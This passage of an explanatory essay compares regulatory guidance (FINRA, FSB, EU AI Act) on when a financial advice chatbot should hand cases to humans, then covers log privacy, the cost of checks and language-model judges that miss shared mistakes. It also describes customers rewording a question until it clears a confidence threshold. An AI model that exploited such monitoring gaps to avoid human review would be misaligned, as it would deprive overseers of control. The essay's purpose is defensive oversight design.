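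FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, was more specific in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It suggested that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model they used and when. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it suggested that firms consider where to involve a human. It left firms to decide the score or amount at which a person should step in.

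The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes thresholds in its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but leaves firms to set them. The draft gives a low confidence score as one reason for a human to step in. It also mentions human approval for agents' transactions "above a certain value", and suggests that firms define when a system should move from one form of human oversight to another, for instance after its performance drops.

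The draft also says firms should document who is responsible for oversight at each stage and have staff who did not design the system monitor it. They should track when people override the AI, investigate reviewers who approve everything, and keep audit trails of agents' transactions. An examiner could check all of these in BankGPT's log, but not the reason for 0.92, which the draft's advice on human oversight doesn't ask firms to record.

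In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". That seems wise, because an unsure employee can usually explain what worries her, while an agent may need someone else to set its threshold.

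The FSB's 12 practices are voluntary, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that they are not binding international standards. This is how the four texts compare:

| | Is it binding? | Does it name thresholds? | What does it want firms to record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 | No | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
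| US model-risk guidance of 2011 | No | Not for hand-offs | Models, validation and overrides |
| FINRA's 2026 report | No | No, only where to involve a human | Prompts, outputs and model versions |
| FSB practices | No | Yes, but without values | Responsible staff, overrides and agents' transactions |

New York's Part 504 is more direct than any of them because it requires firms to document the assumptions behind their thresholds, but it applies to transaction monitoring, not advice.

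### Privacy

A log of mortgage questions would contain people's incomes, debts and plans to have children. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal text as possible and recording who looks at the log. They also warn against using the log to monitor staff, which is tempting when every entry shows how long an adviser took to call.

Hashing a name doesn't make it anonymous. Anyone with a list of the bank's customers could hash every name and see which hash matches Nora's. The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each name before hashing it, or by using case numbers instead and storing the list that links them to names elsewhere.

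A bank can also delete personal data without altering an append-only log by storing conversations separately, each with a deletion date, and keeping only the hash, the score, the action and the adviser's verdict in the log. After the bank deletes Nora's conversation, the chain remains valid, and a reviewer can still count her case as a useful hand-off. The reviewer can no longer check whether the adviser was right, so the bank should finish its sample reviews before the deletion date.

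### Cost

Storage costs very little. If each entry takes two kilobytes, 10,000 questions a month produce 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Staff time is more expensive, at $8,000 a month to check 200 answers at $40 each. But 230 bad answers at $500 each cost customers $115,000 in the same month, so the bank would struggle to argue that checking is disproportionate. A small lender with 300 questions a month could check 20 of them and judge the results over a year.

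Banks may want to use another language model for the checking. Dussert tested four small models as judges of whether answers met legal and other standards. On 49 examples with an existing answer key, the models agreed with the key 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and reordering the questions on their checklist lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models would probably do better, but banks would still need advisers to review a sample of cases and check the model's verdicts against their own.

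Dussert also proposes sending a case to a human when several such judges disagree, but leaves testing this to future work. The method would save staff time only if disagreement was a reliable sign that the answer was bad. If all the judges made the same mistake, they would agree, and nobody would look at the case.

### Trade secrets

A threshold is rarely worth much to a competitor, though a company may object that it is confidential. If another bank learned that BankGPT hands off below 0.92, it couldn't use that figure without the same model, prompt and score, and it might need a different threshold anyway if its advisers cost more. The test questions and the details of the scoring method are more valuable, and BankGPT's bank has good reason to protect them.

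Signed references help only in part, because a reviewer can use them to confirm that an entry is genuine but must read the entry to judge the threshold. The bank can give a regulator or an auditor access under a duty of confidentiality. It could publish a shorter version with the threshold's value, the date of the last change, the share of questions handed off and the result of the latest sample check. None of these would let a rival copy the chatbot.

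### Customers who adapt their answers

People can also use a published threshold to get around a hard rule, as Ruth could by changing her answers to the robo-adviser. The bank can reduce this by checking facts such as income against its own records.

A confidence threshold is harder to exploit, since Nora doesn't know that her question scored 0.89 and can't choose to score 0.93. But she could keep rewording it. If each new wording had a 20% chance of reaching the 0.92 threshold, four attempts would give her a 59% chance of getting an answer. Keeping the threshold secret wouldn't stop her, because she doesn't need to know it to keep trying. A better defence is to keep the case with the adviser after the first hand-off, even if a later wording reaches the threshold.

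Most people who ask which mortgage to choose have little reason to cheat, because they would only get worse advice. People who want something other than advice, such as a particular drug or a loan, have more reason. Money launderers have the most, and publishing a bank's alert limits would show them how much they could move unnoticed. For these systems, the full record should go to the regulator and the independent reviewers, and the public version should leave out the threshold's value.
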